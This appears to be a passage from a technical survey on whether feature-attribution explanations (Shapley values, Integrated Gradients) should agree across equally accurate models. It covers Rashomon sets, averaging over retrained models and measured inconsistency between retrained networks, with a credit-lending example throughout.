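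They still list agreement between models as a possible measure, but mainly of plausibility, which is how well explanations match human expectations. DFKI's online catalogue warns that high or low agreement does not always reflect an explanation's quality, because different architectures may learn different but equally valid rationales.

In *Properties of Explanations*, Christoph Molnar calls consistency between models "somewhat tricky" because agreement is desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships, but he considers stability within one model always desirable. His caveat about consistency often matters in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that explanations of models with identical predictions credited different features in more than a third of cases.

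Differences between explanations can also help people choose a model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes "model relativism", the principle that explanations should reveal differences in behaviour between similarly accurate models. If one of a lender's two best models relies on age and the other does not, the lender needs explanations that show this.

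Research on language models that explain their own answers provides some evidence that explanations contain information specific to one model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's own explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour. These written explanations are not attributions, but one would expect this result if models reach the same answer in different ways.

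### Two models and a copied feature

The two credit models with duplicate measures of card debt can be checked by hand. Suppose model A's measure, $x_1$, comes from the bank's own records and model B's, $x_2$, comes from a credit bureau. As before, model A computes risk as $2x_1$, model B computes it as $2x_2$, and the applicant has a value of 1.5 on both measures.

The lender's staff can find out what each model relies on by changing one entry at a time. If they set the bank's figure to 0, model A's output falls from 3 to 0 and model B's stays at 3. If they set the bureau's figure to 0 instead, only model B's output falls. This confirms that both models' attributions are faithful, with 3 for the bank's figure and 0 for the bureau's in model A, and the reverse in model B. No single attribution can be faithful to both models in this sense, and an impossibility theorem extends this result to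 other cases.

The difference matters when the two records disagree. Suppose the bureau confuses the applicant with someone else and records 1.5 when her true figure is 0. Model A gives her a risk of 0, and model B gives her 3. If model B rejects her, she needs to know that the decision depended on the bureau's record, because that is the record to dispute. US law also favours this kind of explanation, because it requires a lender's reasons to relate to factors the lender scored.

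Many researchers have assumed the opposite. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how researchers evaluate faithfulness and found an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, any method that explains models A and B differently is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without defending it, and whether it is reasonable depends on what "the same predictions" means. Models A and B match on every past borrower, but not on every possible input.

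### Models that match on every possible input

The argument for identical explanations is much better when two networks give equal outputs for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call such networks functionally equivalent, and implementation invariance requires their attributions to be identical, because an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, however the network calculates that output. If a network has more weights than it needs, training can arrive at two different sets of weights that compute the same function, perhaps because of the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues see no reason for the attributions to change with the starting point.

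They give an example of two small networks, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0. Otherwise, both subtract 1 and any positive $x_2$ from $x_1$, and replace a negative result with 0. The networks therefore compute the same function, and both output 1 when $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks. An older method, DeepLIFT, passes differences from the baseline back through the network one layer at a time. It gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$, only because $g$ subtracts the 1 at an earlier step.

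SHAP also satisfies implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, because it uses only a model's outputs. But the requirement does not apply to models A and B because they are not functionally equivalent. When the bank's figure is 0 and the bureau's is 1.5, model A outputs 0 and model B outputs 3.

Anyone who wants models A and B to have the same explanation therefore needs a stronger requirement, that models matching on all realistic inputs get the same explanation. One version of the Shapley value meets this requirement.

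### True to the model or true to the data

To calculate a Shapley value, one needs the model's expected output when only some features are known. There are two common ways to fill in the unknown features. Write $x_S$ for the applicant's known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

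Interventional Shapley values use $v_{\text{int}}$, which fills in the unknown features with values from the records of all borrowers. Conditional Shapley values use $v_{\text{cond}}$, which uses only the records of borrowers who match the applicant on the known features. The table gives the expected outputs for the applicant with 1.5 on both measures.

| Known features | Model A, interventional | Model B, interventional | Either model, conditional |
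|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank's figure only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bureau's figure only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the conditional column, learning either figure reveals the other, so whichever figure arrives first raises the expected output from 0 to 3 and the other adds nothing. Each figure arrives first in half of the orderings, so each scores

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(3-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3-3) = 1.5$$

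This is why SHAP's original definition, which uses conditional values, gives both models the same explanation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that conditional values are a mistake. They point out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. To measure an input's contribution, one should therefore imagine setting that input by hand and leaving the others unchanged. Setting the bureau's figure by hand has no effect on model A's output, so the figure should score 0.

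*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they reflect correlations between features. Chen and colleagues tested each kind on a task.

For their first task, lending, they trained a logistic regression model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order of rank, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising because, for a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is its weight times its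 distance from the average, which is how much the model's score falls when the feature is set to its average. The test also changes features one at a time, which real applicants often can't do. For example, an applicant who pays off her card debt lowers both the bank's figure and the credit bureau's figure.

Chen and colleagues' second task was finding genes that affect the response to a drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values. A biologist would want this result, since a gene the model dropped may be the one that affects the response.

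Chen and colleagues also spread the credit by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights and so tends to share weight among correlated features. Interventional values for this model recovered more of the true genes than those for the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

The same remedy would work for the credit models. The sum of squared weights is 4 for model A or B, but 2 for a model that computes risk as $x_1 + x_2$. If the lender added a penalty on squared weights, every retraining on the same data would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weights. The interventional attributions would then be equal too, and they would be faithful as well as consistent. However, the lender would have to change its model, not just the explanation.

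### Why the choice of model may not matter to the applicant

People who receive an explanation often want to learn about the world or their own situation, not about one lender's formula. Nothing in the lender's data favoured model A over model B, so if a letter cites the bank's figure and not the bureau's, that difference may be an accident of training. The detail is of no use to the applicant as long as the two records agree.

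For any number $c$, the model $(2-c)x_1 + c\,x_2$ also makes the same predictions as A and B for every past borrower. With $c = 1{,}000$, the interventional attributions for the applicant are −1,497 for the bank's figure and 1,500 for the bureau's. She would learn from a faithful letter that the bank's record of her debt counted enormously in her favour. Few training procedures would produce such a model, but it fits the past data as well as A and B do. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that many such models exist whenever features constrain one another, because adding any such constraint to a model does not change its output on real data.

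Conditional values do not have this problem. Suppose the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on realistic inputs. Their conditional expectations then also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Since a Shapley value averages differences between two such expectations, no feature's attribution can differ by more than $2\varepsilon$:

$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2\varepsilon$$

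For example, if two models' risk scores are always within 0.01 of each other, their conditional attributions are within 0.02. Interventional values have no such limit, and they differ by 3 for models A and B even though $\varepsilon$ is zero. Equal accuracy does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because two models that are each wrong 20% of the time may be wrong about different people.

Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, its conditional values approach a measure of how informative each feature is about the outcome. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten. This supports using conditional values to learn about the world, although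 an informative feature may not be a cause of the outcome.

#### Two answers about discrimination

Either kind of explanation can mislead auditors who check for discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a lender's model that must not use a certain feature, and doesn't. Conditional values may still be non-zero for that feature, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the lender broke the rule. In their test, a model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but the other seven all had non-zero conditional values.

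Frye and colleagues describe the opposite error. They trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar. An auditor who saw only the interventional value might think that the network no longer treated men and women differently. Auditors can use interventional values to check whether a model uses the entry for sex, and conditional values to check whether its predictions still vary with sex through other features.

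Conditional values are also harder to estimate, because the relationships between features are usually unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi show a problem with estimating them directly from the training data. If no other borrower shares any of the applicant's exact values, any one feature is enough to identify her record, so every feature gets an equal share of the credit, whatever the model does. Two models with the same prediction for her and the same average prediction would then have identical explanations, but those explanations would not show which features mattered.

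In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise that sets features by hand but discards unrealistic combinations. This avoids relying on a model's behaviour far from the data, and they found it less sensitive to correlations than conditional values. But it cannot separate exact copies. If the bank's and bureau's figures are almost equal in every realistic combination, setting one also fixes the other, and each again gets about 1.5 of the credit.

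### Naming the question

Much of the dispute disappears once the lender says which question its explanation answers. The table lists three questions that the applicant with 1.5 on both measures might ask.

| Question | How to answer it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of my records did the model use? | Interventional values | Bank 3, bureau 0 | Bank 0, bureau 3 |
| Which facts about me help predict the model's output? | Conditional values | Bank 1.5, bureau 1.5 | Bank 1.5, bureau 1.5 |
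| What would happen if I paid down my debt until both figures were 0? | Run the model on the new figures | Risk falls from 3 to 0 | Risk falls from 3 to 0 |

Supporters of agreement and supporters of model-specific explanations could both accept that the answers to the first question should differ and the answers to the other two should match. Both could also require identical explanations for functionally equivalent models. They could ask anyone who publishes Shapley values to state which version they used, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as often the most consequential choice in the method.

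A lender could also answer the first two questions together. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting an attribution into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from relationships between features. A simple way to do this is to report the interventional value and the adjustment needed to reach the conditional one. For model A, the bank's record would get 3 from the model and an adjustment of −1.5, and the bureau's record would get 0 from the model and an adjustment of +1.5. The applicant could see that the model used only the bank's record, and that the bureau's record contained the same information.

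## The case for explaining all equally accurate models together

Interventional and conditional values both explain a model that the lender has already chosen. If nothing in the data favours model A over model B, the choice is arbitrary, and an explanation of either model leaves out the other. Some researchers therefore explain all the equally accurate models together, reporting what the models share and how far they differ. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest approach, which is to "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree".

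Suppose a lender trains three equally accurate credit models, and they divide the importance among three features like this:

| | Credit use | Recent inquiries | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.383 | 0.20 |
| Range | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.20 |

On average, credit use comes slightly ahead of inquiries, but the ranges for the two features are identical. A ranking limited to what all three models support places both features above income but leaves them unordered relative to each other, because model 2 reverses the order found in models 1 and 3. Researchers have developed each of these summaries into a method.

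### The range of importance

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici measure how much a model $f$ relies on a feature by scrambling that feature and comparing the losses:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ on the original data}}$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest value among all the models in the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}$:

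$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} MR(f)\Big]$$

If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature. If the highest is close to 1, no good model relies on it much.

The duplicate measures of card debt show how these ranges can mislead. Model A does not use the credit bureau's figure and model B does not use the bank's, so the lowest reliance on each figure is 1. The highest has no limit, because $(2-c)x_1 + c\,x_2$ fits the data equally well for any $c$, and scrambling either figure does more damage as $c$ grows. Restricting the size of the weights would make the range finite. A reader might conclude from these ranges that a lender does not need information about card debt, although all of these models depend on it completely. Fisher and colleagues solve this problem by defining reliance for groups of features as well as single ones.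 If an analyst scrambles both figures together and keeps each borrower's pair intact, every model in the family has the same loss, and the range shrinks to a single value.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the tool, so they fitted a broad class of flexible models to its published scores and calculated how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion holds only if at least one of the accurate imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

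Separate ranges also hide trade-offs between features. In the three credit models, the importances of credit use and inquiries always add up to 0.8, so one rises only when the other falls. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) preserves this information by recording each good model's reliance on all the features as a single vector.

### Rankings that every good model supports

Two features can have overlapping ranges even if every model ranks them the same way. For example, if one model scores them 0.50 and 0.40 and another scores them 0.35 and 0.25, the ranges overlap between 0.35 and 0.40, but the same feature comes first both times. Laberge and colleagues therefore compare the features within each model. For a prediction at input $x$, feature $i$ ranks no higher than feature $j$ only if

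$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \in \mathcal{R}$$

The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of features unranked. It explains a single prediction, such as one applicant's, whereas model class reliance describes a whole dataset.

Before ranking the features, Laberge and colleagues remove any whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. They then prove that every relation in the partial order also holds for the average attributions or average ranks of any group of models from the set. Without the rule about signs, this could fail. For example, a feature that scores 0.4 in one model and −0.4 in another would rank above a feature that scores 0.3 in both, even though the first feature's average is zero.

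One example of the method uses five neural networks trained on simulated data. The true function treats the first two of its four features identically, and the fourth has no effect. At the input examined, the attributions averaged across the networks were 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15 for the four features in order. An analyst using these averages would wrongly conclude that the second feature mattered more than the first. In the second most accurate network, the first feature had the larger attribution. The partial order therefore leaves those two unranked relative to each other, places both above the third, and omits the fourth because the sign of its attribution differs across the networks.

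Laberge and colleagues give two reasons for requiring all the models to agree, even though one model can then rule out a conclusion that holds for the other 999. First, the model that disagrees is as acceptable as the rest, and if it were less accurate, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it. Second, majority voting can produce contradictions. If three models rank three features A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

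The result still depends on the tolerance, because a model just inside the limit can remove a statement. Laberge and colleagues plot the number of surviving statements against the tolerance and look for a value at which a small increase would remove few more. For models of house prices between $50,000 and $500,000, they accepted an extra error of $200. In all the good models, the quality of materials and finish was then the main reason for one expensive house's high price. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the price in the best model, but its effect had the opposite sign in other good models, so the partial order left it out.

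They also compared two people with different COMPAS scores: a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, who scored 3. The best-fitting imitation attributed part of the gap to race. Among models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, all ranked age first, but some gave race a negative attribution. This does not show that COMPAS ignores race, since the imitations used seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

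Agreement among models can also be falsely reassuring. For one woman with a low predicted income in an income dataset, no acceptable model gave much weight to gender, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a result in court. But the models also used marital status and relationship, so their predictions could still vary with sex, as in Frye and colleagues' test.

### Allowing for different data

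The Rashomon set can change when the data change slightly. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a dataset of 124 observations, each the same size as the original and drawn at random with replacement. The number of models in the set varied from ten to more than 10,000. On a scale where 0 means no importance, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would think the feature dispensable based on the first sample but essential based on the second.

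Their method finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ for each of $B$ bootstrap samples and calculates the share of its models in which feature $j$ has an importance of at most $k$. It then averages the shares:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}$$

Suppose one sample has 10 good models, of which 4 ignore a feature, and another has 1,000, of which 900 ignore it. The average of the two shares, 0.4 and 0.9, is 0.65. Pooling all 1,010 models would instead give 0.90, because nearly all of them come from the second sample. Repeating the calculation for every $k$ gives the full distribution of the feature's importance, not just its minimum and maximum. With 738 samples, the estimated share at any $k$ is within 0.05 of the value that unlimited samples would give, with 95% confidence.

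Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulations in which they knew which features produced the outcome. Their method and four competing methods all separated every relevant feature from the irrelevant ones. In a harder test, they calculated intervals from one dataset and checked whether these contained the true process's importance values in 500 new datasets. Their method's intervals did so 95% of the time, while each competitor's intervals missed almost every value for at least one feature. Wide intervals make this test easier, so it also matters whether the intervals are reproducible. Across 50 independent datasets from the simulations with noise, the median Jaccard similarity between intervals was 0.69 for their method and below 0.55 for model class reliance and variable importance clouds.

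They then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells. The gene LINC00486, which no published work had linked to HIV, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. Model class reliance could not have singled it out, because the range it gave for the gene included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. The 78.4% figure describes prediction by good models, so it is a reason to test the gene experimentally but not evidence that the gene affects the virus.

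### Averaging over retrained models

People who need one complete ranking can average the attributions of many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, developed a method called DASH for boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree happens to split on the bank's measure of debt and not the bureau's, the remaining errors slightly favour the bank's measure again. Over many trees, that early accident can concentrate the importance on one of two nearly interchangeable features. DASH cancels such accidents by averaging over models trained independently:

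1. Train 200 models with randomly chosen settings, and let each tree use only a random 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose accuracy is close to the best.
3. Select up to 30 of these that differ most in the features they use.
4. Calculate SHAP values for each selected model and average them.
5. Flag features whose SHAP values vary a lot between models relative to their importance.

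The table compares DASH with the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 tuned models and with a simple average over models that differ only in their random seeds. The scores are mean rank correlations between the overall feature rankings from 50 repeated runs. In both simulations, features in the same group have a correlation of 0.9.

| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
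| Simulation, linear | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Simulation, nonlinear | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging independent models. Selecting models for their differences also helps on the breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, but it does not always help. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models regardless of their differences scored 0.976, better than DASH. Building one very large model makes explanations less consistent. On the linear simulation, a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, because all its trees depended on the same early choices.

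Averaging is less effective when models learn different interactions between features, which is one reason all the scores are lower on the nonlinear simulation. Averaging is also slower. DASH took 3.2 times as long as choosing and explaining the best of 30 models.

If half of the lender's retrained models resemble model A and half resemble model B, averaging their interventional values gives the applicant 1.5 for each measure of card debt, the same as the conditional values.

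#### How many models to average

The number depends on how close two features are in importance and how much the difference between them varies. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between the two features over all retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. If the models are independent, the gap in an average over $M$ models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. Assuming that it follows a normal distribution, the chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order is

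$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep this chance at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645. Squaring both sides gives the formula in Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*:

$$M \ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

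With $\sigma = 0.1$, a gap of 0.05 needs 11 models and a gap of 0.01 needs 271. If the true gap is zero, the features are tied, and no number of models is enough to rank one above the other. In the example with three credit models, the gaps between credit use and inquiries are 0.20, −0.20 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.033 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so the lender would need roughly 106 models to trust the order.

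If two teams each train enough models to reach a 5% error rate, their averages will still rank the pair differently in 9.5% of cases, rather than 5%, because either team could be wrong.

Caraker and colleagues report that one pair of breast cancer features differs by only 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models. The pair's order changed in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models, but in none between averages of 50. This is surprising, because the formula predicts a wrong order about 14% of the time with 50 models. A likely reason is that their validation used a pool of only 50 models, in which case every average of 50 would contain the same ones.

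To save time, they suggest training five models first and adding more only if some pairs of features remain uncertain. They estimate from a survey of 37 datasets that this would take about 12 models on average. They also prove an impossibility theorem that motivates reporting ties between interchangeable features.

### Selective ensembles

Averaging explanations does not settle what to tell an applicant whom some good models would accept and others would reject. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use the models' votes to decide whether to predict at all. They train $n$ neural networks with different random seeds, count the votes for each class, and compare the top two classes with a two-sided binomial test. The test calculates how likely a vote at least this lopsided would be if each network chose between the two classes by tossing a fair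 coin. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble returns the class with the most votes, and otherwise it abstains.

With five networks, even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times 0.5^5 = 6.25\%$, so the ensemble always abstains. With ten, a vote of 9 to 1 is enough for it to return a class (2.1%), but 8 to 2 is not (10.9%). With 20, a vote of 15 to 5 is enough (4.1%). For any input, the chance that the ensemble returns a class other than the one most retrained networks would choose is at most 5%. The majority's class may still be wrong, since the networks may make the same mistake.

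The table gives the results, in percent, on seven datasets. "Disagreement" is the share of test cases on which at least two of 24 single networks gave different predictions.

| Dataset | Disagreement, single networks | Abstention, 10 networks | Abstention, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Adult income | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Seizures | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
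| Warfarin dosing | 9.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

When two ensembles of ten or more networks both made a prediction on a test case, they never contradicted each other. On most of the datasets, they rarely abstained. On German credit, however, ensembles of 20 networks abstained on one application in six, so a lender would need another way to decide those, such as human review.

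Black and colleagues also averaged the networks' gradients for the majority class. On average, this doubled the agreement between attributions on their main measures, and agreement kept rising as they added networks. Abstention increased it further, most clearly for German credit. But some of that increase comes from leaving out the hardest applicants, who still need an explanation if a human reviewer rejects them. Some neural ensembles also still score low on agreement.

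### When the average describes no model in use

An average can be wrong about the model that made the decision. If model A rejects the applicant, an average that assigns 1.5 to the bureau's figure misleads her about why. Caraker and colleagues present DASH as a check on a deployed model. They recommend that a bank keep its single model, record that model's attributions beside the average, and note which features are unstable. This helps the bank's staff judge how far to trust the ranking, but the letter to the applicant still has to explain model A.

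The problem disappears if the lender makes its decisions with the ensemble. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear in the model, so explaining the average of $M$ models gives the same result as averaging their explanations:

$$\phi\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k,\, x\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(f_k, x)$$

The average of models A and B computes risk as $x_1 + x_2$, so an attribution of 1.5 to each figure is faithful to it. The identity holds only if the ensemble averages its members' scores. A selective ensemble takes a vote, so its averaged gradients explain the networks' scores, not the vote.

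A partial order can be used without an ensemble, because a statement that is true of every good model is also true of the deployed model, provided that model is in the set. In the example with three credit models, the average ranks credit use above inquiries, which is false for model 2, while the partial order leaves that pair unranked. However, a partial order may contain very little when features are collinear. The bank's figure has a positive attribution in only one of models A and B, so neither measure of debt would appear. Before modelling house prices, Laberge and colleagues kept only one feature from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they suspected that correlated features would produce more disagreement.

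### Finding the good models

Calculating ranges and partial orders requires knowing the whole Rashomon set, but researchers can list every member for only a few simple classes of model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) names rule lists, rule sets and decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced an algorithm that lists all the good sparse decision trees, which are trees with few branches. Model class reliance can then be calculated by finding the minimum and maximum reliance among those trees.

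Newer algorithms have made this search much faster. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) finds the trees in order from best to worst, so an analyst can stop at any point and still have the best ones. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives up the guarantee of a complete list and recovers almost all of the set with orders of magnitude less time and memory. Earlier exact methods required analysts to turn each numerical feature into yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000. More questions allow more possible trees but make the search much harder. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the first exact algorithm that uses the order of the numbers instead.

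*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports that complete lists of good trees are now practical for its experiments, but that the computation required rises quickly as features are added. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also reports that complete lists soon become unmanageable, and describes methods that find only the extremes.

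Laberge and colleagues use such methods for linear models and random forests. For linear models with squared error, the good models form an ellipsoid around the best set of weights, and a formula gives the range of any attribution. The width of this range is proportional to the square root of the extra loss allowed. For random forests, which average many independently trained trees, they trained 1,000 trees on the income data and considered every forest that contained at least 798 of them. The lowest attribution that any of these forests can give a feature is the average of the 798 lowest attributions from single trees, so finding it only requires sorting 1,000 numbers and averaging the lowest 798.

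No comparable shortcut exists for neural networks, so researchers have to train a sample of them. The sample may miss the most extreme models, which makes ranges too narrow, or one that disagrees with the rest, which leaves too many statements in a partial order. Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few networks to be as different from one another as possible, but leave this for future work.

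Computing an average does not require finding the extremes, but it still requires many models. Each ResNet50 takes 70 hours to train, so training 11 would take 770 hours, and training 271 would take more than two years.

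## How much explanations change when a model is retrained or replaced

Training dozens of models to explain one prediction is worthwhile only if the explanations differ enough to matter. Several researchers have measured the difference by retraining a model or replacing it with another kind. Their results range from almost no agreement to perfect agreement, partly because they used different measures and partly because one well-known comparison probably involved no retraining.

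### Telling two networks apart by their attributions

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained image classifiers repeatedly while changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. Some classifiers were trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images. Others were trained to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in 77,483 chest X-rays. For the X-rays they fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network already trained on other images. They explained most of the models with SHAP and some with Integrated Gradients.

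To compare two trained models, they fitted a logistic regression classifier that guesses which of the two produced a given attribution. If its accuracy is $M$, the separability of the two models is $2|M-0.5|$, and the consistency of a group of models is one minus the average separability of its pairs:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big|$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of pairs. If two models give identical attributions, the classifier can only guess, so $M$ is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. For four convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.973 and 0.979. An accuracy of 0.975 gives a separability of 0.95 and a consistency of only 0.05.

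| Model | Images | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1 | 0.94 | – |
| Ensemble of ten residual networks | Digits | 99.1 | 0.22 | – |
| Network with two hidden layers | Digits | 98.1 | 0.07 | – |
| Two convolutional layers | Digits | 99.0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| One convolutional layer | Digits | 98.3 | 0.03 | – |
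| One convolutional layer with Gabor filters | Digits | 95.0 | 0 | – |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4 | 0 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | 80.8 | 0.34 | – |

The score of 0.33 for DenseNet-121 means the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. The result was similar whether the seed, the data order or the dropout rate had changed. Combining networks raised consistency on the digits but not on the X-rays. Support vector machines scored far higher than any network, probably because their training problem has a single best solution for a given dataset, so a new seed or data order changes little. They were also the least accurate models on the digits.

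These scores are easy to misread, because attributions that a classifier can tell apart may still rank the features alike. Suppose two networks give exactly the same scores to 783 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST image, but one network always gives a corner pixel 0 and the other always gives it 0.01. The classifier can identify the network from that pixel alone, so the consistency is 0 even though the two rankings are almost the same. The consistency can also be too high, because the classifier is not given the image that each attribution explains. If one network gives a pixel +1 for half of the images and −1 for the rest, and the other network does the reverse, both produce the same mixture of scores. The classifier then does no better than chance and the consistency is 1, although the two networks give that pixel opposite signs on every image.

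The results therefore show that retraining a network detectably changes its attributions, but not how far the important regions moved. For the X-rays, Watson and colleagues also mapped where the attributions differed. Some differences were in the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look, and others were in the background, where the networks may have picked up different accidental patterns.

They also used two established quality scores to check whether poor explanations could be the cause of the inconsistency. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the change in a model's output when the input changes, and sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Consistency had a correlation of 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. The researchers conclude that such scores cannot detect inconsistency between models, and that if the explanations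 are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the training. With only nine kinds of model explained by SHAP, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. But a weak correlation would be expected anyway, since a faithfulness score tests an attribution against only one model.

### Replacing one kind of model with another

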